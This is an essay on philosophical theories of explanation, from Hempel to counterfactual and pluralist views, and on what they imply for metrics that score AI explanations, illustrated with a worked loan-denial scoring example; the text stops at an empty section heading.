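# Concepts of Explanation and the Choice of Metrics for AI Explanations

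## What an explanation of an AI system is and how one is scored

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Its methods produce explanations of a whole model or, more often, of one of its outputs. An explanation might be a list of the inputs that counted most or a paragraph of reasons. To judge explanations, researchers have built metrics, which are procedures for scoring them. Several hundred metrics now exist, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Some of that conflict may come from faulty measurement, and some may arise because the word "explanation" covers more than one thing. Philosophers were debating whether it does long before researchers tried to explain neural networks.

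### One denied loan

Suppose a lender uses a model that scores each application, and a higher score counts towards denial. The model uses four features: a short credit history (H); high credit utilisation (U), meaning the applicant is using most of their available credit; a past delinquency (D), or seriously late payment; and many recent inquiries (I), the checks lenders make when someone applies for credit. Each letter is 1 if the applicant has the feature and 0 if not.

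score = 4 × H × U + 3 × D + 2.5 × I

The formula multiplies H by U, so a short history or high utilisation alone adds nothing, but together they add 4. The lender denies a loan to an applicant who has all four features and scores 9.5. An approved reference applicant has none of the features and scores 0. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use nearly the same numbers in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* to question how lenders pick the reasons they give to applicants.

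Philosophers call the thing to be explained, such as the fact that a model denied a loan, the explanandum, and whatever is offered to explain it the explanans. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) uses "explanation" for the process that leads from one to the other. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the product, which is a presentation, in terms a human can understand, of how a model reasons, functions or behaves. The second usage is closer to ordinary English. The product can take quite different forms.

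| Form | Example for this denial |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5, short history 2, high utilisation 2 |
| Rationale | Past delinquency and many recent inquiries |
| Counterfactual explanation | With lower utilisation the score would have been 5.5, and the lender would have approved the loan (if it denies only above 6) |
| Mechanistic explanation | A unit inside the network becomes active only when history is short and utilisation is high, and it adds 4 to the score |
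| Text from a language model | "We declined your application mainly because of a past late payment and a large number of recent credit checks." |

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. The numbers in the table follow the Shapley method, which switches the features one by one from the reference applicant's values to the real applicant's and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. This splits the joint 4 equally. A rationale names a subset of the features as the ones that mattered, without numbers. Developers often make one by taking the top few entries of an attribution. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the table, the rationale and the counterfactual have no features in common, but both are correct. Delinquency and inquiries have the largest Shapley shares, but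 removing either one alone would leave the score above 6.

All three forms depend only on how the model's output varies with its input. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts and steps inside the network, which could be completely different in two networks that give every applicant the same score.

Lenders and their suppliers can also have a language model write the explanation. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a model to predict bad credit risk from 1970s German loan records. They computed attributions with SHAP, a widely used tool based on the Shapley method, and gave the three largest to a language model along with the applicant's profile. One resulting letter told an applicant that the main obstacle was a 48-month repayment period, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and that their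 credit history had counted in their favour. Such a letter is far easier to read than a column of decimals. But the language models also produced plausible but false statements, so a written explanation can be wrong even when the attributions are sound.

In other systems, the language model both makes the decision and explains it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes systems that write the explanation before, after, or along with the answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, looks like an explanation, but researchers have to test whether those steps produced the answer.

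### Who is asking

The applicant, the developer and the regulator can all ask why the model denied the loan, but they mean different things by it. The applicant wants to know what separates this application from an approved one, to change it or to catch a mistake in the lender's records. If the utilisation figure is wrong, a notice that names only delinquency and inquiries gives the applicant no reason to check it. The developer may suspect that the model relies on something irrelevant, and is interested in this denial mostly as evidence of that. The regulator worries that the lender has given an innocent reason in place of a discriminatory one, and so needs to know whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

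Designers of explanation systems already account for such differences. In a credit approval example, *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) gives data scientists general rules for how the model rates credit, loan officers prototypical customers to compare with, and customers the factors that would need to differ to change their own result. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, trained a language model to explain mortgage decisions in one style for loan officers and another for consumers. They warn that instructing a language model to address a different audience can change its decision as well as its wording, so their system uses separate parts to learn the decision and the tone.

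### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing or reasonable, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) found that many authors conflated the two, and it made the distinction standard in research on language technology. A letter that gave low income as the reason for the denial would be plausible but unfaithful, since income is not among the model's four inputs. It is faithful to say that a short credit history adds nothing unless utilisation is also high, though a loan officer may find this odd. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and believes that the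 explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's "true reasoning process", whereas Shanklin and colleagues define it in terms of the model's behaviour for a particular input. If two networks have identical scores but different internals, an explanation of one of them can be faithful under one definition but not the other.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. If it seems strange, either the explanation or the model may be at fault, and a faithful explanation of a badly trained model should seem strange. Judging explanations by looking at them was nevertheless common for years. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced new ways of explaining models, published at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence,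 which in practice meant a few examples that looked right, and only one in five included a study with users.

The number of metrics has since grown. Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature up to about January 2025 and found more than 360 individual metrics in 362 publications, which they sorted into 41 groups of similar ones. Earlier reviews had reported between 10 and 90. The new total covers only metrics that a computer can run without human participants. One reason for the growth is that researchers often introduce a metric as a by-product of a new explanation method, to demonstrate that method's advantages, as Wang and Wang (2022) observe in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. The terminology is also inconsistent. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, drew on eleven surveys and found papers that use one name for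 different metrics, and different names for the same property.

### Three families of metric

Most metrics in the literature belong to one of three families, based on the source of the score: the model's own responses, people's opinions, or people's performance.

Tests on the model need no human judgement. A common one for rationales is comprehensiveness. The tester removes the features in the rationale, runs the model again and records how far its score for the original output falls. A large fall counts in the rationale's favour. In the loan example, replacing the delinquency and the inquiries with the reference applicant's clean record lowers the score from 9.5 to 4. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but their results can be very misleading. Wang and Wang masked the pixels of photographs in order of supposed importance and measured an image classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell faster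 when the order was random than when it came from Grad-CAM, a well-known attribution method, but this is not good evidence that a random order explains the classifier better. Gipiškis and Kurasova describe one way such tests can fail, in which masking makes an image so unnatural that the model's confidence drops for that reason alone.

Another family of metrics uses people's ratings. Cheng and colleagues asked loan professionals to rate explanations for their relevance to risk and their fit with the decision, and asked consumers to rate them for clarity, fairness, trustworthiness and whether they offered something to act on. Both groups preferred the specially trained model to the untrained one. But for the consumer texts, the last stage of training rewarded qualities such as readability and politeness while the decision rule stayed fixed, so better wording can raise consumers' ratings without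 changing how well an explanation matches the model. These ratings are evidence about plausibility and about how people feel they have been treated, which a lender has good reason to care about.

Outcome metrics record what people achieve with an explanation. In one experiment that Jacovi and Goldberg cite, researchers compared explanations by having people answer trivia questions with a model's help. But an explanation can improve people's answers without accurately describing the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, ignore the punctuation and get more answers right, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on the model's reasoning. Someone who only wants to know when to rely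 on the model might accept such explanations, but a regulator could not.

### Where two metrics can part ways

Metrics from different families often conflict because they measure different properties. Conflict between metrics that share a name is harder to interpret. Shanklin and colleagues show that each of three established faithfulness tests can reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. To locate the source of such reversals, they adapt a political science scheme that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. Political scientists had faced the same problem in measuring democracy. Two indices can score the same country differently because their makers disagree about what democracy is, because they turned a shared idea of it into different definitions, or because one of them measured it badly.

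Two researchers could disagree about the concept of faithfulness. One might hold that a rationale is faithful only if the network's internal computation uses the features it names, while the other holds that it is faithful if removing those features lowers the model's score. They differ over which facts about the model are relevant, and no experiment on the model would resolve their disagreement.

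Researchers who share a concept can still differ over its specification, the precise version of the requirement that a metric tests. Suppose two researchers agree that the model's scores decide whether a rationale is correct, and both are given the rationale "delinquency and inquiries" for a denial. One takes it to mean that the denial depends on these features, and tests it by removing them. The other takes it to mean that these features are enough for a denial, and tests it by removing everything else. The rationale only lists features, so it does not determine which reading is right. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflicts they examine to differences in specification, and argue that the specification has to come from how the explanation is used.

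Disagreement can also come from the measuring procedure. Two researchers may want to measure the same quantity, such as the average fall in the score when random approved applicants' values replace the named features, but estimate it from different samples. One estimate can then be more accurate than the other. A larger sample will improve the estimates, but it won't settle a dispute about specification. Measurement theorists use the term construct validity for whether a metric measures the property it is named after, and that question has no definite answer until someone has fixed the specification.

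### Three claims that go by the name of pluralism

The same scheme applies to the word "explanation". A concept of explanation is a standard for what counts as an explanation. People may hold different standards, or they may share one and apply it to different questions. These cases are hard to tell apart in the literature because authors use "pluralism" for several claims of very different strength.

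The mildest view is that one event can have several explanations. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) defends a version of this view in which some of those possible explanations fail to explain the event in a given context. For example, the late payment helps to explain the loan denial, and so does the combination of a short credit history and high utilisation.

A stronger claim is that there are many kinds of explanation. Rice and Rohwer (2021), in *How to Reconcile a Unified Account of Explanation with Explanatory Diversity*, collect causal, mechanistic, statistical, mathematical and other kinds from the philosophy of science. An engineer gives a mechanistic explanation of a bicycle's motion by describing how its parts work together. The explanation of why a mother cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among five children is mathematical, not mechanistic.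 But Rice and Rohwer think that one concept covers all of these kinds. They treat explanation as a cluster concept, defined by a list of features. Several overlapping subsets of these features are each sufficient for something to be an explanation, and no single feature is necessary. If they are right, one concept is compatible with any number of kinds. In work on AI, Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes types of explanation by what people want from them, such as exposing a model's inner mechanisms or justifying its use, and holds that different types have different evaluation criteria. Adding separate criteria for each type brings this view closer to the strongest claim, that there are many concepts of explanation.

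The number of philosophical theories of explanation is poor evidence for the strongest claim, because the theories may all be attempts to describe one concept. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) lists at least five definitions of explanation, one for each theory it considers, and finds no complete agreement among them. If all five describe the same concept, at least four of them contain mistakes.

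Similar labels for different positions add to the confusion. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) uses "explanation monism" for the position that there is only one true explanation. Shaheen (2017), in *Explanatory Pluralism and Philosophy of Language*, uses "explanatory monism" for roughly the view that all explanations are similar enough for one general account to cover them. Someone who believes that the loan denial has a dozen correct explanations, all of which meet the same standard, rejects monism in the 2018 sense but accepts it in Shaheen's.

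How to score explanations depends on which claim is true. If events merely have many explanations, a single measure could in principle rank them all. If there are many kinds of explanation, they would need different tests, perhaps changing the input to check a counterfactual and switching off a unit to check a mechanism, but all the tests could still apply the same standard. If there are several concepts of explanation, two metrics could both work properly even when one gives top marks to something that, by the standard behind the other, does not explain the denial at all.

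## The view that there is one concept of explanation

Monism, the view that there is one concept of explanation, holds that every genuine explanation meets one common standard. Monists accept that explanations come in different kinds. *The Prospects for a Monist Theory of Non-causal Explanation in Science and Mathematics* (Reutlinger, Colyvan and Krzyżanowska, 2020) defines a monist as someone who thinks non-causal explanations share at least one of the features that make causal explanations explanatory. A pluralist thinks that two or more separate theories are needed to cover both kinds.

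The dispute is about explanations of why something happened or is the case. People also speak of explaining what a word means or how to bake a pie, but the main theories were never meant to cover these uses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*.

Since 1948 philosophers have proposed several candidates for the common standard, and counterexamples have weakened most of them. Pluralists often take this record as evidence for their view, but Shaheen points out that a counterexample to one theory does not refute monism, and that later theories have handled cases that defeated earlier ones. The counterexamples also give monism some support, because philosophers with very different theories mostly agree about them. For example, they agree that the length of a shadow does not explain the height of a flagpole. This agreement is easier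 to understand if they are all applying the same standard.

### Deduction from laws

The modern debate dates from 1948, when the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim published *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They took explaining to be a matter of answering the question "why?" rather than only "what?", and they proposed that a scientific explanation is a deduction. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, set out its form:

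L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (statements of particular facts)

Therefore, E (the explanandum)

The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, every statement in the explanans must be true, and the deduction must need at least one of the laws. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). Hempel thought such an argument explains an event by showing that the event was to be expected. In the loan example, the scoring formula and the cut-off of 6 take the place of laws, although they hold only for one lender's model. The applicant's four features are the particular facts, and together with the formula and the cut-off they entail the denial.

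Some deductions of this form explain nothing. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and this explains why the shadow is that long. One can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but this does not explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, only a loan applicant with all four features can score 9.5, so anyone who knows the formula can deduce from that score that the applicant once paid late, but the score does not explain the late payment.

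The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave a different kind of counterexample. No man who regularly takes birth-control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them. It follows that Jones will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

An obvious diagnosis is that Hempel left out causes. He was unwilling to simply add them because he thought the idea of a cause itself needed analysis, and he hoped to analyse it in terms of laws.

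### Relevance, processes and unification

In 1971 Salmon proposed statistical relevance as the condition. Within a group A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B if it changes the probability of that outcome:

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

On Salmon's account, birth control pills do not explain why Jones, a man, does not become pregnant, because the probability of pregnancy among men is zero with or without them. Among women, the pills change that probability. Salmon treats an explanation as a collection of all the relevant factors with their probabilities, rather than as an argument, so it can explain unlikely events as well as likely ones. If a coin lands heads nine times out of ten, for example, Hempel's model allows the toss to explain heads but not tails, because his extension of the model to statistical laws requires the explained event to be highly probable. For Salmon, the toss explains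 either result equally well, because nothing else influences which one occurs.

Salmon's theory also seems to give the right answer about the barometer. Barometer readings are correlated with storms because air pressure affects both. Given the air pressure, the reading makes no further difference to the probability of a storm, so it does not explain the storm. But *Scientific Explanation*, an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the probabilities would show the same pattern if the reading changed the air pressure and the pressure then caused the storm. In that case the reading would be part of the explanation. Since the statistics are the same in both cases, an explanation must involve more than statistics.

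By 1984 Salmon had turned to causal processes. A moving ball is a causal process because it can carry a mark, such as a scratch, and a moving shadow is not because it cannot. On this theory, explaining an event means tracing the processes and collisions that led to it. In 1995 Christopher Hitchcock objected that the theory does not identify which properties of a process explain the event. A cue stick gives a billiard ball both momentum and a smudge of chalk. The ball carries both to the next ball it hits, but only the momentum explains how that ball then moves. Jones's pills are again a counterexample, because they dissolve and enter his bloodstream by causal processes. Salmon conceded in 1997 that causal processes were not enough. Similarly, a complete record of every number that passes through a neural network would trace how the network reached its output without showing which numbers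 mattered.

Philip Kitcher tried to account for explanation without appealing to causes. In his view, scientists explain facts by reusing a few strict patterns of argument to derive many conclusions. A derivation is an explanation if its pattern belongs to the set that best unifies what scientists accept. This rules out explaining an object's size by its shadow. Scientists already derive the sizes of things from how they formed and what has happened to them since. A pattern that derives sizes from shadows would add no new conclusions, and it would be a poor replacement for the existing pattern because many objects cast no shadow.

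Eric Barnes objected to Kitcher's account in 1992 by pointing out that Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time. Given the forces on the planets, one can derive their future positions and velocities from their present ones, or their present ones from their future ones. Both derivations use the same laws and the same sort of premises, so they are equally unified, but people ordinarily think that only the first explains anything. Kitcher could not reply that physics favours neither direction without giving up his aim of using unification to account for ordinary judgements about causes.

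### Interventions

According to James Woodward's 2003 theory, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C, as in a well-run randomised trial. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Woodward co-wrote, requires a causal explanation to include the actual value of C and a true causal generalisation linking C to E, and E must follow from these. The explanation must also show how E would have differed if C had taken other values. Woodward calls this answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

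The theory handles all three famous counterexamples. Someone who shortens the shadow with a second lamp does not shorten the flagpole. Moving a barometer's needle does not cause a storm, and Jones will not get pregnant if he stops taking birth control pills.

However, some explanations cite things that nobody could intervene on. Under natural assumptions, planets can have stable orbits in three-dimensional space but not in a space with more dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore seems to explain why stable orbits are possible, though no experiment could change that number. Woodward's 2003 theory does not claim to cover such cases, so they do not refute it as an account of causal explanation, but they do mean that it cannot be the single standard a monist seeks.

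### The counterfactual theory

The modern candidate keeps Woodward's what-if questions but drops the requirement that someone could intervene. According to the counterfactual theory, every explanation says what the explanandum depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal. Reutlinger and colleagues identify two conditions that different versions of the theory share:

- **Inference:** the explanans entails the explanandum, or at least makes it more probable: P(explanandum | explanans) > P(explanandum).
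- **Dependency:** if the conditions that the explanans describes had been different in certain ways, the explanandum would have been different too.

Hempel's deductions survive in the inference condition, and Jones's pills fail the dependency condition.

The theory handles many explanations that do not look causal well. In 1736 Leonhard Euler showed why nobody could walk around Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Such a walk is possible only if at most two areas of land have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. The link between the layout and the walk is mathematical, but the layout could have been different, and with any one bridge missing, the walk would have been possible. Similarly, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the strawberry example, 23 strawberries do not divide equally among three children, but 24 would have.

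Michael Strevens defends another form of monism, on which even these explanations are causal. He thinks the layout of the bridges matters because it limits causal processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view less plausible for the strawberries, since the indivisibility of 23 does not seem to result from any structure acting on a process. A counterfactual theorist does not have to decide whether these explanations are causal.

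Explanations in the humanities seem to differ more seriously. Den Boef and van Woudenberg (2023), in *Non-causal Explanations in the Humanities*, searched forty textbooks in archaeology, history, linguistics and literary studies for "explain" and related words. They describe three kinds of explanation that seem not to be causal, and suggest that these strengthen the case for pluralism. In one of their examples, a textbook explains why American historians avoided a dispute about method that divided historians in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. It cites the goals of the New Historians, who wanted to use history to reform society and thought that such a dispute would damage their scientific authority. Although citing people's goals is unlike citing momentum, this explanation still implies that historians with other goals might well have had the dispute, which is information about dependence.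 Den Boef and van Woudenberg also leave open whether their examples reduce to causal explanations. Their survey is good evidence that there are many kinds of explanation, but much weaker evidence that there are many concepts of explanation.

### Facts that could not have been otherwise

The counterfactual theory has more trouble with pure mathematics, where nothing in the explanans could have been different. Marc Lange, a pluralist, argues that the theory fails there. One example is the explanation of why nobody can use a straightedge and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. A circle of radius r has area πr², so the side of the square would have to be √π × r. A straightedge and compass can produce only algebraic lengths, which are solutions of polynomial equations with rational coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not algebraic, so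 the construction is impossible. This explanation meets the inference condition because it is a proof. But to satisfy the dependency condition, the theorist has to say what would have happened if π had been algebraic, which is impossible.

The standard account of counterfactuals, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, makes this difficulty precise. To evaluate "if P were true, Q would be true", one looks at possible worlds in which P is true. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the statement counts as true whatever Q is. On this account, it is true that if Fermat's Last Theorem had been false, Munich would not be in Germany. If all such statements are true, everything depends on every mathematical fact, and dependence is useless as a test of what explains what.

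Reutlinger and colleagues reply that the standard account is wrong. The statement about Munich is surely false, while it is non-trivially true that if Fermat's theorem had been false, his equation would have had a solution. Mathematicians also prove things about objects that may be impossible. For example, in 1982 Peter Hagis and Graeme Cohen showed that any quasiperfect number, which is a number one less than the sum of its smaller divisors, would have to be greater than 10³⁵, although they did not know whether any existed.

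Reutlinger and colleagues evaluate these statements by the same steps as an ordinary counterfactual. To decide whether a plate would have broken if nobody had dropped it, one holds most of the past and the laws of nature fixed, supposes that nobody dropped it, and works out what follows. For the circle, one holds most of mathematics fixed, supposes that π is algebraic, and works out what follows for the construction. Logicians can make this rigorous by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones.

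Their statement about the circle, something like "if π were algebraic, the circle could be squared", needs a small repair, because some algebraic lengths, such as the cube root of 2, cannot be constructed with a straightedge and compass. It is enough to suppose that π is rational, since these tools can construct the square root of any rational length.

Reutlinger and colleagues also examined a sample of 20 publications by mathematicians and found 42 sentences of the form "if this were so, that would be so", some with "if" clauses that the writers knew to be impossible. This answers the complaint that only philosophers talk this way. But it is weak evidence about explanation, since some of the sentences come from proofs by contradiction, and Reutlinger and colleagues accept that mathematicians might be able to do without such sentences.

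Reutlinger and colleagues' reply to Lange shows that necessary facts do not refute the theory, but it is incomplete. Mathematical truths are so closely connected that supposing one false, while holding the rest fixed, eventually produces a contradiction. They recommend following only the relevant consequences, but relevance is a large part of what a theory of explanation is supposed to account for.

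The flagpole problem also arises in mathematics. Interventions can show that the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse, but nobody can intervene on a theorem. If two theorems are equivalent, supposing either one false makes the other false, even when only one of them explains the other. The inference and dependency conditions are both necessary, so a complete theory could add a condition about direction. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that monism is "a live option" and do not claim that the counterfactual theory covers every explanation in mathematics or science.

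### One standard and many presentations

Monists account for the apparent variety of explanations by separating what makes something an explanation from how someone presents it. The field equations of general relativity explain why starlight bends near the sun. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, they may enlighten a physicist but mean nothing to anyone else. Monists hold that the explanation is equally correct whether or not the audience understands it.

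Hempel needed this separation to deal with everyday explanations. "My knee hit the desk and tipped over the inkwell" explains the spill without mentioning a law. He treated it as a sketch of a fuller explanation that would include a law. Peter Railton later proposed that every event has an "ideal explanatory text" containing all the relevant causes and laws, and that ordinary explanations convey parts of it.

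The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two good objections to Railton. By his measure, any statement that narrows down what the ideal text contains has explanatory value, including the statement that it is more than a hundred words long. And if neither the speaker nor the listener knows the text, it is hard to see how it could help either of them understand anything. These objections apply less to the counterfactual theory. Someone who learns that the ink would not have spilled if the knee had missed the desk knows something the spill depended on, without relying on a hidden text.

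The loan example shows how one set of facts about dependence can support explanations that look quite different.

| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | Denied |
| Longer credit history, or lower utilisation | 5.5 | Approved |
| No past delinquency | 6.5 | Denied |
| Few recent inquiries | 7 | Denied |
| No past delinquency and few recent inquiries | 4 | Approved |

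The counterfactual explanation about utilisation comes from the second row, and the rationale "delinquency and inquiries" can come from the last. The Shapley attribution and the counterfactual pick out different features but don't contradict each other, because the attribution explains the score and the counterfactual explains the decision. A developer may want the whole table, while the applicant wants one row. A letter that attributes the decision to low income matches no row, so it is not an explanation even if it satisfies its reader.

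### Shaheen's defence of conceptual monism

Shaheen defends monism as a claim about what words mean, arguing that people in every field use the same explanatory vocabulary to express the same general concepts. The ordinary concept of explanation is imprecise, so philosophers can sharpen it in several ways, but this does not give the word "explanation" several meanings. "Tall" does not become ambiguous because one airline sets the threshold at 185 centimetres and another at 190. Similarly, two metrics with different precise definitions may both be sharpened versions of a single concept. To show otherwise, a pluralist would need evidence that "because" changes meaning between fields, and Shaheen finds none.

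Some pluralists reply that if one concept covers every explanation, it must have almost no content. Shaheen answers that "because" at least has a direction, so if A is true because of B, then B is not true because of A. José Díez, Kareem Khalifa and Bert Leuridan had offered gases as a counterexample, since one can say that the pressure is high because the temperature is high, and also the reverse. Shaheen thinks that people can assert both together only when "because" introduces their grounds for saying something, as in "He likes her, because he brought her moss." Bringing the moss is a sign that he likes her and did not cause him to. Likewise, one can work out the pressure from the temperature or the temperature from the pressure.

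Shaheen also rejects the complaint, from a group of philosophers in Ghent, that Hempel should have interviewed scientists or studied their writings to find out what they seek. Hempel was proposing a precise replacement for a vague idea and said that he was not describing scientific practice. Scientists may also produce understanding without a view about what form an explanation takes. This defence works better for Hempel than for Shaheen, because anyone who identifies concepts with the meanings of words needs evidence about how people use those words, and Shaheen's own case rests on such evidence.

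Shaheen is also less of a monist than he first appears. In a footnote, he says there are two sets of explanatory concepts, one causal and the other based on a causal metaphor. He admits that it would be "a little bit disingenuous" to call his view monistic outside this debate.

### What monism implies for metrics

If an explanation is correct information about dependence, the basic test of an AI explanation is whether its claims about dependence are true. A tester can use the explanation to predict how the output would change if the input changed, then change the input and run the model. "You would have been approved without the late payment" fails this test, because the score would still have been 6.5. Researchers can similarly test claims about the inside of a network by altering its units.

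Woodward's definition of an intervention also helps to identify bad tests. Masking part of a photograph may lower a classifier's confidence only because the image now looks unnatural, and not because the content of that part is missing. The masking is then not a proper intervention on that part, so the fall in confidence is not good evidence about the part's effect on the output.

One accurate explanation can be more informative than another. Woodward measures the depth of an explanation by how many what-if questions it answers about the explanandum. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground. Newton's law of gravitation is deeper because it also gives the speed if the Earth had a different mass or the body were much higher up. By this measure, the full scoring formula explains the loan denial more deeply than a single counterfactual does. An accurate description of another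 lender's model would add nothing, because this denial does not depend on it.

Critics object that such a measure always favours the most detailed explanation, which for a neural network might be a printout of all its weights. Woodward has since argued that broad factors can make finer details irrelevant, at least approximately. Once the values of the four loan features are fixed, how a network computes the formula makes no further difference to the score. An explanation of the score can therefore omit those details, though an explanation of how the network computes the score must include them.

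On this view, people's ratings of clarity or trustworthiness measure only presentation. A high rating cannot compensate for a false claim about dependence, so averaging ratings with accuracy would be a mistake. Users' performance is also only indirect evidence, because people can do better with a system's help without learning what its output depends on. This sharp division depends on rejecting psychologism, the view that producing understanding in someone is part of what makes something an explanation. If psychologism were true, some tests on people would measure more than presentation.

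Even a monist should not expect all accurate tests to agree. The rationale "delinquency and inquiries" passes a test of whether the denial depends on those features, but it fails a test of whether those features are enough for a denial, because they score only 5.5 by themselves. Both results are facts about dependence, so a monist can accept both.

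## The view that there are several concepts of explanation

Pluralists about concepts think people use several standards to decide what counts as an explanation, and that none of these standards reduces to the others. Suppose two people both know the full table of scores and decisions for the denied loan. One says the late payment does not explain the denial, because the lender would have denied the loan without it. The other says it does, because it added 3 points to the score. A monist would say that one is wrong, or that one is explaining the decision and the other the score. A pluralist can say that both are right about the decision, each by a different and legitimate standard.

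### Two grounds for pluralism

In *Experimental Philosophy of Explanation Rising*, Colombo (2017) argues that there are several concepts of explanation. Experimental philosophy uses surveys and experiments to study the concepts that philosophers argue about. According to the abstract, as quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, this view fits the many models of explanation in the philosophy of science, and evidence from the psychology of explanatory judgement supports it.

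The models may all be attempts to describe one concept, so it is more useful to look at what scientists do. Overton (2013), in *"Explain" in scientific discourse*, used text mining and random sampling to study scientists' explanations. The explanations took diverse forms, which Overton thinks at least partly justifies the split among philosophical theories. In *The variety of explanations in the Higgs sector*, Stöltzner describes similar variety within one field. Physicists who study the Higgs particle give explanations that fit at least four philosophical accounts, and Stöltzner finds no single conception that they use consistently across the field.

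Like the textbook survey by den Boef and van Woudenberg, these studies are better evidence that there are many kinds of explanation than that there are many concepts of explanation. A physicist who gives a statistical explanation one day and a unifying one the next may be applying the same standard to two questions.

The psychological argument for several concepts is more direct, because a concept of explanation is a standard that someone applies. But an experiment would have to show that people switch standards, not just that they weigh parts of one standard differently. Someone who chooses restaurants by price on weekdays and by the food on Sundays does not have two concepts of a restaurant. Rice and Rohwer interpret Colombo's evidence in roughly this way. If explanation is a cluster concept, where several sets of features are each sufficient and none is necessary, then each of the main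 theories should match some of people's judgements. We would then expect the findings that suggest several concepts even if people had one flexible concept.

A more basic objection is that people's judgements are the wrong kind of evidence. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, points out that people often accept explanations they ought to reject, and concludes that a theory of when explanations succeed need not respect such judgements. This is surely right about whether a given explanation is correct, but it is less convincing about what people mean by "explanation", since their judgements are the obvious evidence for that. Shepherd and Justus (2015), in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, distinguish identifying what a concept contains from evaluating it. Experiments are a rigorous way to do the first, but it is less clear what they contribute to the second. So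 even if Colombo is right that people have several concepts of explanation, we need a further argument to show that a metric should follow all of them, or any particular one.

### Four senses of one word

Some philosophers think the word "explanation" itself expresses several concepts. Craver distinguishes four ways of talking about explanation, using the example of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell.

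| Sense of "explain" | Craver's example | A version for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative act | Jon, a lecturer, explains the action potential | The loan officer explains the denial |
| Text or representation | The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations, explains it | The letter explains the denial |
| Cognitive act | Jon's mental representation of the mechanism explains it | The officer's grasp of the formula explains the denial |
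| Objective structure | The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains it | The applicant's record and the scoring formula explain the denial |

Craver's evidence is that the subjects of these sentences sound wrong when joined. "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" is odd because Jon explains it by telling people about it, while the flow of ions explains it by producing it. "Jon, Hodgkin and Huxley explained the action potential to the class" sounds fine, if Jon had invited the other two. Craver admits that the cognitive sense is strained in English, where people would normally say that Jon understands the action potential. He also notes that the German verb *erklären* lacks the ambiguity, because it contains the idea of making something clear.

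The distinction helps sort out failures. Jon's lecture can fail because it is false, because it is true but too difficult, or because the students are not listening. A letter to a loan applicant can fail in the same three ways. A test on the model could reveal that the letter is false, but not that it is too difficult. Readers' ratings might reveal the difficulty. If the applicant never reads a good letter, an outcome metric will record a failure, but rewriting the letter may not help.

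This sort of ambiguity gives pluralism little support, however, because the senses are so closely connected. *What can polysemy tell us about theories of explanation?* treats them as related by a regular transfer of meaning, like the two senses of "newspaper", which can mean a company or the thing the company prints. Craver holds that a representation conveys explanatory information when, and only when, it describes the objective explanation, so the objective sense sets the standard of correctness for the others. Whether Jon's lecture is correct, for example, depends on what produces action potentials. But there is still plurality within the objective sense, because Craver lists several things the objective structures might be, including causes, laws, reasons, symmetries and statistical relations.

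### Separate concepts or dimensions of one explanation

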